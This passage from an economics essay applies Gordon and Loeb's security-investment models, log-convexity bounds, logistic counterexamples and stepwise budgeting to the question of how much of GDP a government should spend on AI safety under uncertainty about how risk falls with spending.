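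Gordon and Loeb's cap of 37% of the expected loss offers a different kind of help, because it limits the budget without requiring the exact curve. With v as the probability of a breach before any new investment and z as the amount invested, their two families of curves are

v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1).

The formula on the left is a shifted power law. The one on the right is an exponential, but its rate of decline, α × ln(1/v), depends on v, the vulnerability of the information. The rate is about 460 times lower when v is 99% than when it is 1%, so a firm might do best to leave its most vulnerable information unprotected. A government that used this curve for AI could conclude that it should spend nothing because catastrophe was almost certain. Jones's exponential, by contrast, declines at the same rate whatever the starting risk.

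Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, gives a short proof that the cap holds on any log-convex curve. In the notation used for AI budgets, and ignoring the rising cost of lost consumption, the first-order condition is −R′(s) × W = 1. The logarithm of the risk therefore has a slope of −1/(R(s) × W) at the best budget. A convex curve lies above its tangents, so following this tangent back to zero spending gives

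ln R(0) ≥ ln R(s) + s/(R(s) × W).

Let q be the budget divided by the expected loss that remains, s/(R(s) × W). Rearranging gives

s/(R(0) × W) ≤ q × e^(−q).

The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/e, at q = 1. If the risk curve is exponential, the logarithm of the risk is a straight line, so the two sides are equal. In that case, the budget reaches the cap when spending equals the remaining expected loss.

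Lelarge also explains why log-convexity might be common. Suppose a firm can choose from many protections, each of which multiplies the risk by a fixed factor, whatever else the firm has bought. The firm first buys the protections that lower the logarithm of the risk most per dollar. If it can buy fractions of a protection, the resulting curve is log-convex. The earlier price-list story for the power law is a special case of this argument, which holds for any list of prices as long as the protections work independently.

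For a country, the rising cost of lost consumption tightens the limit to

s ≤ R(0) × W × (1 − s)²/e.

With a starting risk of 1.01%, no log-convex curve can justify spending more than about 25% of GDP when W is 122, or 4.2% when W is 12.2. When W is 12.2, knowing that the elasticity is 0.01 at 0.1% of GDP lowers the limit to 1.7%, the optimal budget for the exponential curve. Justifying 4.2% would require the risk to decline at a rate of about 24, but that elasticity implies a rate of 10, and on a log-convex curve the rate can't rise as spending increases.

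Logistic curves can escape these limits, as the gentle one does with its budget of 5.0% of GDP at W = 12.2. According to Willemson, Kjell Hausken gave the first counterexamples to the cap, including the curve

v/(1 + γ(e^(φz) − 1)).

This is the plain logistic, rescaled so that the risk equals v when the firm invests nothing. When γ is below one half, early dollars reduce risk less than later ones.

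An intelligent opponent can also create a threshold. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* adds an attacker who chooses how many times to try. Attacking is worthwhile only if each attempt's chance of success is above roughly c/G, where c is the cost of an attempt and G is the gain from a successful attack. A defender who lowers the chance below that point stops the attacks. The best budget can therefore jump, and the model's defenders generally need to spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb would advise. Spending against people who might use AI to design a virus could deter them in the same way. The comparison is weaker for an AI system that escapes control, since nobody knows what would deter it.

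Computer security has far more data than AI safety, but even there researchers have little evidence about the curve's shape. Willemson's *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* discusses a study of email viruses that favoured Gordon and Loeb's exponential curve. The study compared it only with their shifted power law, and several curves could produce the ratios of breach probabilities it used. A government that relies on the 1/e rule for AI is therefore betting that safeguards work independently, or at least that they don't need each other.

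### Raising the budget in steps

A government could raise spending a little, estimate the effect, and decide again, instead of choosing a budget once. This would avoid committing 20% of GDP based on an extrapolation.

A country would learn very little about the curve from its first increases in spending. If it doubles spending from 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP, the elasticity rises to 0.02 on the exponential and stays at 0.01 on the power law, a difference that would be easy to miss. At 1% of GDP, the elasticity would be 0.01 on the power law, 0.09 on the exponential with a floor, 0.10 on the exponential, 0.12 on the gentle logistic and 0.28 on the steep one. A rough estimate could then rule out the power law and perhaps identify the steep logistic. The other three would still be hard to tell apart, though their best budgets range from 11.4% to 20.5% of GDP with W = 122.

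Each new estimate also needs data. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025), attacks come in clusters, so an attack makes more attacks likely. An organisation that raises its security spending when it sees an attack does significantly better than one with a fixed plan. But it learns only how often attacks arrive. The model takes the breach curve as known, and the best policy doesn't depend on whether earlier attacks succeeded. For AI, the government needs to learn the curve itself, and it can't do so by counting past catastrophes.

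A company that doesn't know the risk curve would have to rely on indirect signs, such as failed safety tests, near misses or expert assessments of risk. Even safety spending is hard to measure. Gan reports that Anthropic plans its computing power as a single pool, and that its 6% estimate for safety depends on best-effort labels from one week.

Delays make it harder to tell which curve applies. If research takes five years to reduce risk, a country on an exponential curve will see no reduction for the first few steps and may conclude that it is on a power law. On a steep logistic curve, a rule of stopping when results disappoint would end the programme just before it started to work.

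The other danger is that a catastrophe happens before the country learns which curve is right. Suppose W is 122, the exponential and the power law are the only possibilities, and five years of spending reveal which is right. The country can start at 1% of GDP and raise its budget if the exponential is right, or start at 20.5% and cut it if the power law is right. The table gives the loss, in years of consumption, if the country starts with the wrong budget.

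| Budget for the first five years | Catastrophe can strike only at the end of the decade | Risk is spread evenly over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of GDP | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| 20.5% of GDP | 0.09 | 0.11 |

In the middle column, only total spending over the decade matters, as in Jones's model. A country that spends little at first can catch up by spending 33% of GDP for the last five years, and it loses little by waiting. In the right-hand column, spending in each half of the decade affects only the risk in that half. Later spending can't undo the danger of the first five years, so the country's loss is almost six times as large.

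Starting high limits the loss in both cases, because a government can cut a budget but can't reverse a catastrophe. It would also make the curves easier to tell apart, since their elasticities at 20.5% of GDP are 2.05 and 0.01. In Gan's model, the best policy also starts with a large safety share and then reduces it, because knowledge that researchers gain early protects against all the later danger.

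No country could usefully spend $6 trillion on AI safety next year. The case for starting high also disappears when W is 12.2. In that case, with the risk spread evenly, starting at 1.7% of GDP, the optimal budget under the exponential, would lose 0.07 years of consumption if the power law is true. Starting at 0.12%, the optimal budget under the power law, would lose less than 0.01 years if the exponential is true.

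A government can also slow the technology instead of waiting to fund safety. Gan cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society should adopt a risky technology gradually if it learns about the dangers over time. Slower adoption would give a stepwise safety budget more time to produce evidence before the most dangerous systems arrive. It would also delay the technology's benefits, a loss that a budget for research and testing leaves out.
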